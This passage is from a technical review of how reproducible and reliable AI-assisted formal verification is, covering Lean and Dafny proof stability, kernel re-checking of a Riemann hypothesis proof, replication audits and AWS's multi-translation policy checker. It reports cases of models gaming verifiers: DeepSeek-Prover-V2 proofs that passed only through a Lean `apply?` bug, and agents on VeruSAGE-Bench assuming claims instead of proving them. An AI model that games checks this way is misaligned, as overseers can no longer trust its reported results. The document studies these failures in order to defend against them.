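A more promising approach is to generate refactored versions of the program automatically, check every valid proof against them and keep the one that still passes after the changes the developers expect to make. Mandiga and Li didn't test this rule, but their software can already do the necessary checks without calling the model again. The other valid proofs would also be worth saving, since one of them may still pass after a change that breaks the first choice. For Dafny, an equivalent test would shuffle and rename the queries from each candidate and favor the candidate that always verifies.

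How easily a broken proof can be repaired also matters. When Mandiga and Li added the new helper's name to a single line of the proof, they repaired 51 of 54 eligible reference proofs but only 58 of 85 from the models. The reference proofs broke more often, but a simple script could usually fix them, so they may take less work to maintain if developers run such a script after every refactoring.

### New versions of Lean and its library

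Lean's kernel doesn't search for proofs, so it avoids the main cause of solver instability. However, a Lean proof file refers to definitions and theorems in the library Mathlib by name and uses commands that do search, and both the library and the commands change often. *Lean Refactor* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes near-weekly releases that rename theorems and reorganise parts of the library, so projects have to use exactly the Lean version that their copy of Mathlib requires. Language models add to the problem because they learned the library as it was before their training ended. They may use a name that no longer exists, or write a proof that stops working after the next upgrade.

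*The Footprint Moved*, from the small website Artificial Wasteland, describes what happened when the site's 26 saved proof files were run under a newer release of Lean. Two files no longer compiled, and eight theorems in the others listed an additional axiom, although their text had not changed. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so auditors check this list to see what a theorem depends on. The cause was harmless. In one case, Lean 4.36.0 had removed an internal fact that 4.35.0 used, and it found another route that relied on one of Lean's standard axioms. An auditor who compared the two lists without knowing this might have suspected tampering.

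Upgrades can also affect a theorem's statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five Lean benchmarks. When researchers first released ProofNet, Mathlib had no definition of a "perfect set", so they wrote out the condition. A later version uses Mathlib's new definition. Mathematicians treat the two as the same, but in Lean someone has to prove them equivalent before a proof of one version of the theorem can serve for the other.

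Benchmarks have also split into separate copies with undocumented corrections. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list five widely used versions of miniF2F and note that papers often don't name the one they used. The versions can differ substantially. One competition problem is to evaluate a new operation, defined as aᵇ + bᵃ, at a = 2 and b = 6. Some copies include the definition, while another requires only a proof that 2⁶ + 6² = 100. Another problem is to prove an inequality and find when its two sides are equal, but some copies omit the second part.

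Even two versions of the same benchmark copy can differ. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search for faults and prove that they are real, for example by finding a counterexample to the theorem. In one Lean 4 copy of miniF2F, they found 13 such faults in a version from November 2023 and six in the current one. The same model could score differently on the two versions, and readers could mistake the difference for the effect of a model update.

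### Theorems that never reached the kernel

The audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues also describes a fault that made Lean 4.9.0 appear to accept unproved theorems. The command `apply?`, which searches the library for a fact that proves the current goal, could fill the goal with an internal placeholder without recording an error. Normally, Lean would later warn that the theorem was incomplete. But if the proof also contained a certain kind of type error, Lean stopped processing the theorem before sending it to the kernel, and the warning never appeared. Lean reported no errors, so an evaluation script that looked only for errors counted the theorem as proved.

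At least three solutions from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this fault, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. One of these problems is to prove that a × b ≤ n, where a and b are the dimensions of a block of ones inside a special n × n matrix. The model's answer converted a × b into another type of number, which caused the type error, and left the inequality to `apply?`. Lean's developers fixed the fault in version 4.20.0.

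Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that models trained by reward will find and exploit any such loophole. However, Breitner, who works on Lean, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. The two positions are compatible, because a small model that produces many attempts can hit a fault by accident, and training may then reward the model for exploiting it.

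Independent re-checking catches this fault because it doesn't rely on the absence of error messages. Lean can export everything it has accepted as a plain list of definitions, theorems and complete proofs, and a separate checker reads this list and verifies each step. In the matrix example, the theorem wouldn't be on the list. But the checker must be told which theorem to look for. If it only confirms that every item on the list is valid, it will report success even though the theorem is missing.

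The comparator tool, described earlier, looks for specific statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say it doesn't address the `apply?` fault, but it should reject a file that lacks the required theorem.

Faults in the kernel itself require a different defence. AI agents have become good at finding them, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) refers to two investigations of such bugs in August 2026 alone. A second kernel written separately in another language probably won't contain the same mistake. Lean now comes with four additional kernels and a command that runs them all.

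One of the four, con-leche, has a proof that it is consistent, meaning it can't accept a proof of a contradiction unless set theory contains one. Claude wrote the kernel and its consistency proof under Breitner's supervision, and the official Lean kernel checked that proof. Con-leche could still go wrong if the compiler that built it had a bug, so Breitner used AI to produce con-ron, a version in another language. The two share a design, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with nanoda or lean4lean, which other developers wrote independently.

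### Replaying the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, mathematicians used these tools on the most famous result that AI has helped to prove. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the claim that all zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, have real part 1/2. It has deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's Claude. Its 175,187 Lean files contained about 17 million lines, far too many for anyone to read before deciding whether to believe it.

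The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the statement and the proof were correct. They checked four things. Experts had carefully examined Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis before this proof existed. Dozens of people compiled the files and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files matched Mathlib's statement exactly. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

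Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. All the files compiled, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel accepted every file on replay, and nanoda accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the results depend on. Rubinstein published the scripts so that others could repeat the check.

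None of this required rerunning Claude or knowing the prompts, model version or temperature. The theorem statement also came from Mathlib, not the model, so the most serious problem with generated specifications didn't arise.

Replay still took some care. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the version of every tool, a digital fingerprint of each file and the problems encountered. Lean4lean initially stopped on five of the 175,187 files because they exceeded its default step limit, and accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. The lean4lean version included with the latest Lean release couldn't read files from the older Lean version that the proof used. The con-leche and con-ron versions in that release didn't support one kind of definition in the proof, so they returned no verdict. A newer con-leche accepted the whole proof in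 just over three minutes. A less careful report might have counted these problems as failed replications, although no checker had found an error.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same theorems, about 76,000 lines long. Rubinstein's replay took five hours, and all six kernels accepted the proof. The rewrite was derived from the first proof, so it doesn't show how often Claude would find a proof from scratch.

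Many AI-written proofs have had much less scrutiny. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) set out the four tests a week before Alpöge's announcement. It also discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. About 45% came with some Lean code, but as of 12 November, nobody had systematically applied the tests to them.

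## Published results and attempts to repeat them with other model versions

Replaying a saved proof doesn't require the original model. Repeating a study of how well a model performs is harder, because the provider may have since replaced or withdrawn the model. For example, a later team would have to guess many of the details behind the published score of SpecVerify, the system mentioned earlier that formalises engineering requirements with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

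### How SpecVerify works

Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, tested SpecVerify on a set of aerospace control problems from Lockheed Martin. The set contains ten designs made in Simulink, a graphical tool for control systems. The researchers converted nine into C programs of 41 to 251 lines and dropped the tenth, an autopilot, because they couldn't find a library it needed. The nine programs come with 58 requirements in ordinary language.

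In the first of the pipeline's two stages, Claude reads a requirement and the C code and writes a semi-formal specification, which states when the requirement applies and what must then be true. As part of this, it matches the words of the requirement to variables in the code. For example, one program receives three copies of a sensor signal and must output the middle value when no sensor has failed. Claude expressed "no failure" as `rtDW.Delay1_DSTATE[2] == 0`.

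In the second stage, Claude turns the specification into assertions, which are conditions that the C program must satisfy at a given point. It adds helper variables where a requirement depends on earlier states or on the number of times an event has occurred. ESBMC then searches for inputs that violate an assertion. An engineer could correct the specification between the two stages, but nobody did so in the experiment.

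### What the 46.5% measures

The researchers took most of the right answers from earlier analyses of the same systems with two other tools, NASA's CoCoSim and the Simulink verifier SLDV. When the tools disagreed, the researchers ran the program on the reported counterexample to see whether the error was real. On this basis, 12 requirements hold, 17 fail and 29 have no known answer, mostly because the calculations are too complex. The paper gives the last group as 39% of the total. That looks like a mistake, since the three groups add up to 58, the total in the results table, and 29 is half of 58.

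SpecVerify settled 27 of the 58 requirements, or 46.5%. Wang and colleagues call this figure "verification accuracy" in the abstract and a completion rate in the conclusion. The second term is better, because half the requirements have no known answer and a tool that matched every known answer would score only 50%. They attribute most of the unsettled cases to ESBMC running out of time, not to bad assertions, so the score is a poor measure of how well Claude translates requirements.

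The researchers compared Claude's assertions by hand with the properties that people had written for the CoCoSim study, and judged 46 of the 58 (79.3%) logically equivalent. Of the other 12, Claude had attached two to the wrong requirement. In another case, the CoCoSim team had assumed that the aircraft's weight is greater than zero, which the documents never state. The human-written properties also had errors. In one, the CoCoSim team had connected a constant 0 where the design should add 1, so their check ignored inputs above 50.

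The 95% Wilson interval for 27 successes in 58 requirements runs from 34% to 59%. This is probably too narrow, because it treats the requirements as independent, and requirements from the same program tended to succeed or fail together. SpecVerify settled all 13 requirements of one program, a finite-state machine, and none of the 17 from three others. The paper also marks the 13 state-machine requirements as "training cases" without explaining the label. If the researchers used these requirements to develop the prompts, they are a poor test. Without them, the score is 14 of 45, or 31%, with an interval from 20% to 46%.

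The interval allows for luck in a single run, but not for wording, version or environment variation, because every result came from one set-up.

### What a later team would have to guess

Wang and colleagues name the version of ESBMC (7.7) and the laptop they used, but not the temperature or the Claude snapshot, meaning the dated, fixed version of the model. They cite Anthropic's October 2024 announcement, which suggests they used that month's snapshot. The OpenAI model in the comparison is harder to identify because the paper calls it "ChatGPT 4.0", "ChatGPT 4" and "ChatGPT 4o1", and cites a help page that covers both o1 and GPT-4o. The paper prints no prompts, though it links to a public repository of code and benchmarks, and it mentions no repeated runs.

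The choice of model made a large difference. With ChatGPT in place of Claude, the same pipeline settled 15 requirements, 13 from the state machine and two from outside it. With Claude, it had settled 14 outside the state machine. In 23 cases, ChatGPT's assertions had errors such as faulty syntax or wrong variable names. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, couldn't do any of the tasks.

Dantas and colleagues, whose survey shares an author with the SpecVerify paper, acknowledge that the evaluation doesn't systematically address reproducibility across model versions, prompt wordings and deployment environments. They call the 46.5% an initial feasibility demonstration. They also describe SpecVerify as a direct partnership with Lockheed Martin, but the original paper's authors are all at the University of Manchester, and the only link to the company it describes is the use of Lockheed Martin's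 benchmark.

Anyone can reproduce one of SpecVerify's findings without a language model, by running the sensor program on three numbers. The program finds the middle of three values by computing their mean and choosing the value closest to it. ESBMC found that this fails for a ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁴, b ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and c ≈ 2.0. The middle value is c, but a is so large that b and c are lost to rounding when the program adds the three numbers. The computed mean is a/3, b and c appear equally far from it, and the program picks b. CoCoSim had missed this error because it calculates with exact fractions.

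### An audit of 85 papers

The details missing from SpecVerify are often missing from other research on language models. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, examined 85 papers from two 2024 software engineering conferences. Eight did not name the model, only 29 gave the temperature, and 50 reported the prompts.

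They then tried to repeat the 69 studies that used OpenAI models. Only 18 came with code and data that looked complete, and they could get only five of those to run. They repeated each of the five up to 30 times, stopping early if the cost reached about $500. They counted an original figure as reproduced if it fell within the middle 95% of the new results. None of the five studies had all its original figures reproduced.

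| Task | Result of the reruns | Known obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Translating code between languages | Not reproduced: 46–55% of translations from Python were correct, compared with 79.9% originally | No GPT-4 snapshot named |
| Summarising code | Not reproduced: better than the original in Java, worse in Python and PHP | Main model withdrawn; no snapshot named for the other |
| Writing regular expressions | Not reproduced: 5 of 26 figures within range | One model withdrawn; a later GPT-3.5 snapshot used; evaluation code missing |
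| Finding vulnerabilities in C and C++ | Partly reproduced: about two-thirds of figures within range | No snapshot named; faults in the code |
| Parsing log files | Partly reproduced: 25 of 32 figures within range, most others close | Code for one measure missing |

Run-to-run variation probably doesn't explain the translation result, because even the best of 15 runs reached only 56%. A different GPT-4 snapshot or an undocumented step in the original procedure might explain it, but the audit can't show which. In the study of code summaries, the conclusion changed as well as the scores. With the newer snapshot, the original paper's proposed method of adding information to the prompt still helped slightly in Java but did worse than the simpler baseline in Python and PHP.

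A figure can also count as reproduced only because the new results vary widely. In one setting of the vulnerability study, precision (the share of alarms that were correct) ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 runs. The original figure, 75.2%, falls within that range, but so would many other figures.

Most of the obstacles were unrelated to language models. Of the 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data, and another 15 provided too little to use. Among the 18 that looked usable, the most common problems were missing files and unspecified library versions, though at least four also relied on models that OpenAI had withdrawn. Of the 16 papers with ACM's badge for reusable artefacts, half no longer met its requirements a year later.

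Angermeir and colleagues could not test OpenAI's promise that a fixed snapshot stays stable, because too few of the studies had named one. None of the five studies they reran was about formal verification, but they quote a 2024 paper that was. In it, Pirzada and colleagues used language models to write loop invariants for bounded model checking, and warned that "it is unlikely that exact replication of our results will be possible". They still expected similar results to be obtainable, and the warning applies to their success rate rather than to any invariants they saved.

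### Repeating a study before the model disappears

A more successful replication used the original snapshot and most of the original materials. In *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026) repeated part of a study in which models fix faulty Python programs after receiving different kinds of feedback, such as test results or compiler messages. They used tests to check whether each repair worked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 60.2% of the programs on average, compared with 60.8% in the original, and GPT-4o repaired 55.6%, compared with 56.4%. In both studies, test results were the most useful feedback overall.

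The differences are larger on each problem set than in these averages. On HumanEval, one of the two sets, GPT-4o's success rate with test feedback fell from 85.6% to 78.7%, a drop of about 11 of the 164 problems. On the other set, it rose from 37.8% to 42.1%. Lalonde and colleagues consider such differences normal for language models. They may be right, but they made only one attempt per program in each setting, so they did not measure how much results vary between repeated runs.

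While the researchers were conducting their study, Anthropic deprecated the snapshot they were using, claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022. Deprecation is a provider's notice that it intends to withdraw a model. The researchers had to complete all their Claude runs before the deprecation date. SpecVerify probably used the same snapshot, so a team that wants to repeat it now will probably have to use a different model, and won't be able to separate the model's effect from the effects of the undocumented details.

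Even a result that holds up on the original model may not apply to others. In *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection*, Iuliano, De Vito and Di Nucci (2026) repeated a study that asked GPT-4 to find security flaws in 142 blockchain contracts. They used the same prompts and made five runs. GPT-4 again found most of the flaws and raised many false alarms. Gemma-3, a far smaller model, had similar results, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite and RWKV-7 raised fewer false alarms and missed many more flaws. The models differ in size, training data and design, so the experiment doesn't show which of these matters. OpenAI had scheduled the three model snapshots used in the original study for shutdown in 2026.

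None of these replications covers formal verification, so they don't show whether SpecVerify's 46 equivalent translations would still be equivalent with a newer Claude, or whether the same requirements would be mistranslated. To find out, an independent team would need to rerun a published verification study with the original model snapshot, then change only the model and compare both the specifications and the verdicts.

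### Newer models on the same proofs

The closest evidence for verification comes from benchmarks on which one team runs several models. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) collects 849 proof tasks from eight Rust systems, including operating systems and storage software, that experts had already verified with Verus. The specification is fixed, and the model has to write the proof. The table shows each model's results with a general-purpose coding agent, which let it run Verus and revise the proof any number of times.

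| Model | Tasks proved | Average cost per task | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | $0.81 | 3.3 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 50% | $1.30 | 3.7 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | $6.65 | 9.2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | $5.61 | 7.2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | $13.65 | 15.3 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released in 2025, four months after its predecessor, Sonnet 4. It proved 17 percentage points more of the tasks at a slightly lower cost. Opus 4.5 belongs to a more expensive line, so its lead over Sonnet 4.5 is not due only to its later release.

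Opus 4.5's lead over Sonnet 4.5 also depends on whether the models are given helper lemmas. Human experts had used such lemmas in 460 of the proofs, and the benchmark normally gives the model their statements. On these 460 tasks, Opus 4.5 proved 92% and Sonnet 4.5 proved 71%. When the researchers removed the lemmas, the figures fell to 87% and 57%, so the gap grew from 21 percentage points to 30. Without the lemmas, Opus 4.5 cost an average of $52 per task.

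Anyone who repeats the experiment with a later model needs to consider memorisation, since the model may have seen the human proofs in training. One of the eight projects, an operating system called Atmosphere, was not yet public when the experiments started. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 did about as well on it as on the whole benchmark, which suggests that they weren't relying on memory. Its developers have since published it, so this check will not work for models trained later.

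The other is cheating, such as assuming the claim instead of proving it. Without a tool that checks for forbidden changes, Sonnet 4 cheated on 14% of tasks, Sonnet 4.5 on 7% and GPT-5 on 2%. When the researchers told the models to use the tool, all three rates fell below 1.5%. An evaluation that counted cheated proofs as successes would have inflated Sonnet 4's score the most and made Sonnet 4.5's improvement over it look smaller.

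### Tasks that the better model fails

Opus 4.5 proved 120 tasks that Sonnet 4.5 had failed and failed ten that Sonnet 4.5 had proved, for a net gain of 110. The two success rates alone show only that Opus 4.5 failed between zero and 52 of the tasks Sonnet 4.5 had proved, because it failed 52 tasks in total.

Equal totals can hide such changes, as they can with repeated runs. SpecVerify and CoCoSim each settled 27 of the 58 Lockheed Martin requirements, but the two sets differed. SpecVerify settled one more requirement than CoCoSim in each of two programs and one fewer in each of two others.

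Angermeir et al. and Lalonde et al. compare summary scores, not results for individual tasks. Yang et al. report task-level gains and losses in an appendix, and the last column of the table below is calculated from their counts.

| Change | Success rate | Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Share of earlier successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini to GPT-5 | 17% to 50% | 304 | 23 | 16% |
| GPT-5 to Sonnet 4 | 50% to 64% | 146 | 27 | 6% |
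| Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | 64% to 81% | 149 | 6 | 1% |
| Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 | 81% to 94% | 120 | 10 | 1% |
| GPT-5, general agent to specialised agent | 50% to 56% | 137 | 83 | 20% |

The largest loss of previously proved tasks came from changing the agent software rather than the model. The specialised agent breaks the work into small steps, chooses a proof technique for each and normally stops after 20 minutes. It raised GPT-5's success rate by six percentage points, but GPT-5 failed on about a fifth of the tasks it had proved with the general agent. A user who saw only the two success rates would probably expect the specialised agent to prove nearly everything the general one did.

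Some of these losses are run-to-run variation, because each combination of model and agent attempted each task only once. In a second run on three of the hardest projects, Sonnet 4.5 proved about 10% of the roughly 107 tasks it had failed the first time, a gain of around 11. On average, a full second run should lose as many old successes as it gains new ones, so rerunning Sonnet 4.5 would probably lose about 11 tasks in those three projects alone. The switch to Opus 4.5 lost ten across the whole benchmark, so these losses are no evidence that Opus 4.5 is worse than Sonnet 4.5 at any particular kind of proof.

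The results of weaker models vary more between runs. Yang and colleagues ran o4-mini with the specialised agent three times on 100 randomly chosen tasks. It proved 41, 39 and 39 tasks, 56 different ones in total, so it can have proved at most 31 in all three runs. The ranking of the models was the same in every repeated run.

Cost helps explain why the researchers didn't repeat everything. One pass over the 849 tasks with Opus 4.5 cost about $11,600, more than 20 times what Angermeir and colleagues allowed for each study in their audit. Repeating only the ten tasks with apparent losses, five times with each model, would cost about $960 at average prices. If Sonnet 4.5 kept succeeding on a task and Opus 4.5 kept failing, the loss would probably be real.

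A real loss would matter when a program changes and its developers need a new proof. They could try the older model if its provider still offers it, but this may not help often. Together, the four cheaper models in the first table proved 82.3% of the tasks, only 1.4 points more than Sonnet 4.5 alone.

VeruSAGE-Bench can count losses this way because its specifications are fixed. In a pipeline like SpecVerify, where the model writes the assertions, a newer model could appear to solve an additional task just by writing a weaker assertion.

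## A deployed service that formalises each statement several times

A checker can't detect that a model's assertion is too weak, but comparing several translations of the same requirement might reveal it. Amazon Web Services sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that uses this kind of comparison to test a chatbot's answers against a company's written policies, such as an airline's refund rules. Several language models translate each answer into logic, and if their translations differ, the service returns a warning instead of a verdict.

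### From a policy document to a verdict

In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues describe how the service first turns the policy document into logical rules. A language model works through the document piece by piece, writing variables and rules in the standard input language of SMT solvers. If the result is malformed, the model receives the error and tries again. The service then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. The customer can read the rules in structured English, test and correct them, and save a fixed, numbered version.

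AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a rule on parental leave:

```
(isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12) implies eligibleForParentalLeave
```

Suppose a full-time employee with 18 months of service asks about parental leave, and the chatbot replies that the employee is eligible. A model translates the exchange into two premises, isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18, and one claim, eligibleForParentalLeave = true. The solver finds that the claim follows from the premises and the rule, so the verdict is "valid". If the rules contradicted the claim, the verdict would be "invalid".

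A third verdict, "satisfiable", means the claim could be true or false. In an example from An and colleagues, a park charges a senior $35.75 in the low season, and a chatbot tells a visitor that $35.40 is not enough. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged this answer correct. But the solver found that buying $15 of park credit for $9 lowers the total to $35.34, even though using credit also reduces the senior discount.

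A wrong translation can make the solver's verdict wrong, so the service has several models translate each exchange independently (three in the paper's evaluation). Suppose the employee instead writes "2 years", and the policy describes tenureMonths only as how long the employee has worked. Two models might write 24 and the third 2. The solver then counts how many of the three translations support each reading, which gives 24 a confidence of 2/3 and 2 a confidence of 1/3. By default, the service requires 3/3, so it returns "translation ambiguous", along with competing readings and a situation in which they differ. The customer can use these to improve the variable's description.

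One translation supports another if the first logically implies the second. If a model leaves out the length of service, it translates the statement as "full-time employees are eligible". This supports the narrower claim that full-time employees with 18 months of service are eligible, but not the reverse. All three translations therefore reach 3/3 only if each implies the others, which makes them equivalent.

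Comparing formulas in this way is stricter than comparing verdicts. LINC, an earlier system, also translates several times but takes a majority vote over the solver's verdicts, which can match even when the translations differ in meaning.

### What the 99% counts

An and colleagues report more than 99% soundness for the service, as Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) did in an earlier version of the paper. All but one of the later version's authors list AWS as an affiliation. The team ran the competing methods itself, and its test set isn't public.

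They built the test set from ConditionalQA, a collection of questions about policy documents in which many answers hold only under certain conditions. To create wrong answers, they removed conditions, reversed claims or combined contradictory conditions. They acknowledge that these answers may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make. The set has 563 question-and-answer pairs, 377 of them valid. The methods each judged every pair three times, making 1,689 decisions each. Nobody corrected the rules the service extracted from the documents.

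Soundness here means the share of all decisions, including those about valid answers, that were not false approvals, whereas in logic a sound method never proves a false statement. When the service required all three translations to agree, it wrongly approved an answer 10 times, so its soundness was 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%. The possible scores ranged from 67%, for a service that approved every answer, to 100%, for one that approved none.

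| Method | Soundness | Approvals that were wrong | Valid answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three of three translations | 99.4% | 5.6% | 14.9% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, two of three | 99.2% | 6.8% | 16.9% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 98.4% | 7.8% | 28.0% |
| LINC | 99.9% | 1.3% | 6.6% |
| Three language-model judges, unanimous | 98.2% | 7.6% | 32.4% |
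| One language-model judge with extended thinking | 97.1% | 7.3% | 55.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares several sampled responses | 93.0% | 10.8% | 86.3% |

An and colleagues prefer soundness to the error rate among approvals because companies that run chatbots want to know how likely a request is to end in a false approval. A customer who has received a "valid" verdict would care more about the error rate among approvals, which is about one in 18.

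The 1,689 decisions are not independent, because each pair appears three times. Treating them as independent gives a 95% Wilson interval for soundness of 98.9% to 99.7%. Counting the three repeats as one decision widens the interval to about 98.4% to 99.8%, so the true figure could be below 99%.

The service returns a result other than "valid" for most valid answers at every setting: 72.0% with one translation, 83.1% when two of three must agree and 85.1% when all three must. Disagreement between translations explains only some of these results. Lowering the threshold helps little, possibly because the service still adds an ambiguity warning for any reading below it.

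Requiring unanimity across three translations instead of using one reduced false approvals from 27 to 10, but it also reduced correct approvals from 317 to 169. Withholding the same share of approvals at random would have left about 14 false ones, and the difference between 14 and 10 could be due to chance. The test is therefore only weak evidence that unanimity makes each approval more trustworthy.

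Correcting the policy rules may help more. For one airline's refund policy, several hours of human work raised the share of valid answers approved from 25.0% to 45.5% and removed both false approvals. However, this test had only 62 cases, and the people correcting the rules had held out only about a third of them.

A chatbot can also use the service's feedback to rewrite a rejected answer. In a test with policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the approval rate from 9% to 46%. Each rewrite gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. In a separate test with up to ten rewrites, the service approved an answer to one of the 14 questions that the documents couldn't answer.

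### From agreement to correctness

Suppose three translators are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time and all three are wrong 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time. Even if wrong translations always match each other, unanimous agreement is wrong only 0.001/(0.729 + 0.001) = 0.14% of the time. But if all three always make the same errors, they always agree, and their agreement is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single translator.

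A small overlap in the translators' errors removes most of the benefit. If a tenth of each translator's errors come from misreadings that affect all three, and the rest are independent, unanimous agreement is wrong 1.4% of the time, rising to 5.8% if half of the errors are shared.

All three translators in Amazon's service use the same policy rules and variables, so some overlap in their errors is unavoidable. If a rule is wrong, three perfect translations of the chatbot's answer lead to the same wrong verdict. A missing variable has a similar effect. In an AWS example, a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim permission to submit homework late. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the translations can all agree and the verdict can be "valid". The service may list the fake note as untranslated, so customers need to read that list as well as the verdict.

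The evaluation shows signs of shared errors. With one translation, the service approved 4.8% of the answers that weren't valid. If three translations failed independently at that rate, the expected number of answers on which all three failed would be close to zero, but the service falsely approved 10. An and colleagues don't report how many of these came from faulty policy rules and how many from the translators making the same mistake.

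### What models get wrong together

Whether models make the same mistakes depends on how often they fail on the same statements and how often their wrong answers then match. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the first part with 15 open models that judged claims true or false. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

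p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgments from their internal states, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. For two models that are each wrong 10% of the time, the formula gives a 4.2% chance that both are wrong together if they are from the same family and 3.3% if they are from different families, compared with 1% for independent errors. Choosing translators from different companies would therefore help, but their errors would still be far from independent. In the study itself, mixing families had little effect on how often both models accepted a false claim, because differences in accuracy mattered more. For larger groups of models, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that correlations between pairs underestimated, by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3, how often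 all the models failed together.

Language models often choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice tests. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. The wrong answers of more accurate models matched more often. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

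A formal specification can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often wrong specifications agree by asking models to specify programming tasks many times. When two specifications from the same model were both wrong, a solver found them equivalent 25.2% of the time on HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, and 10.1% on harder competition problems. This is the most relevant evidence for formalisation and is more encouraging than the multiple-choice results, but it compares repeated outputs from one model, not translations by different models.

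In one of their tasks, the program must return the largest position at which a list decreases, or −1 if it never does. Of 30 attempts, only five were correct, and eight contained the same mistake, which allowed −1 for every list. Choosing the most common specification would therefore give a wrong one. Amazon's default threshold would usually be safer, because three random attempts would rarely all contain that mistake.

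Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, found a similar problem with security requirements for AWS's own cloud. A model wrote ten formulas for the requirement that all methods in a web interface have logging enabled. Four formulas, the largest equivalent group, also accepted an interface with no methods. Three matched the intended reading, which requires at least one method. For 44 of 64 requirements, all the candidate formulas were equivalent. For the other 20, choosing the largest group produced an unsafe formula five times. A service that required unanimity would have declined to answer in all 20 cases. Accuracy on the 44 unanimous cases would be the best test of Amazon's approach, but Acar and Goldweber report accuracy only for the other 20.

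Redundancy can be useful even when errors aren't independent. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program and found that the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. Two or more of the 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures involved difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Even so, majority voting in groups of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

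### Translating back and forth

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett of Stanford University, presents another check that needs no correct answer for comparison. A model formalises a rule, translates the formula back into English, and formalises that English again without seeing the original. A solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they differ, a model identifies the step that went wrong and tries to repair it, up to three times.

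They tested 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law.

| Rules | Model | Equivalent at first | Equivalent after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 66.2% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.2 usually attributed errors to the first step, regardless of the actual fault. When Claude diagnosed the errors instead and GPT-5.2 still did the translations and repairs, the final rates rose to 90.7% for traffic rules and 94.7% for wildlife rules.

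The check has a serious weakness. Suppose a model formalises "y must end up as twice n" as y ≥ n. An accurate back-translation is "y must be at least n", and formalising that accurately gives y ≥ n again. The formulas match, so the wrong specification passes. If back-translation and re-formalisation were perfect, every formula would pass, right or wrong. Amazon's translators all work from the original text, so a mistake by one of them shows up unless the others make it too.

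A failed round trip may also be weak evidence that the first formula is wrong. Claude attributed most of the failures in its own translations to the third step. It attributed only 25% of the failures on traffic rules and 32% of those on wildlife rules to the first step.

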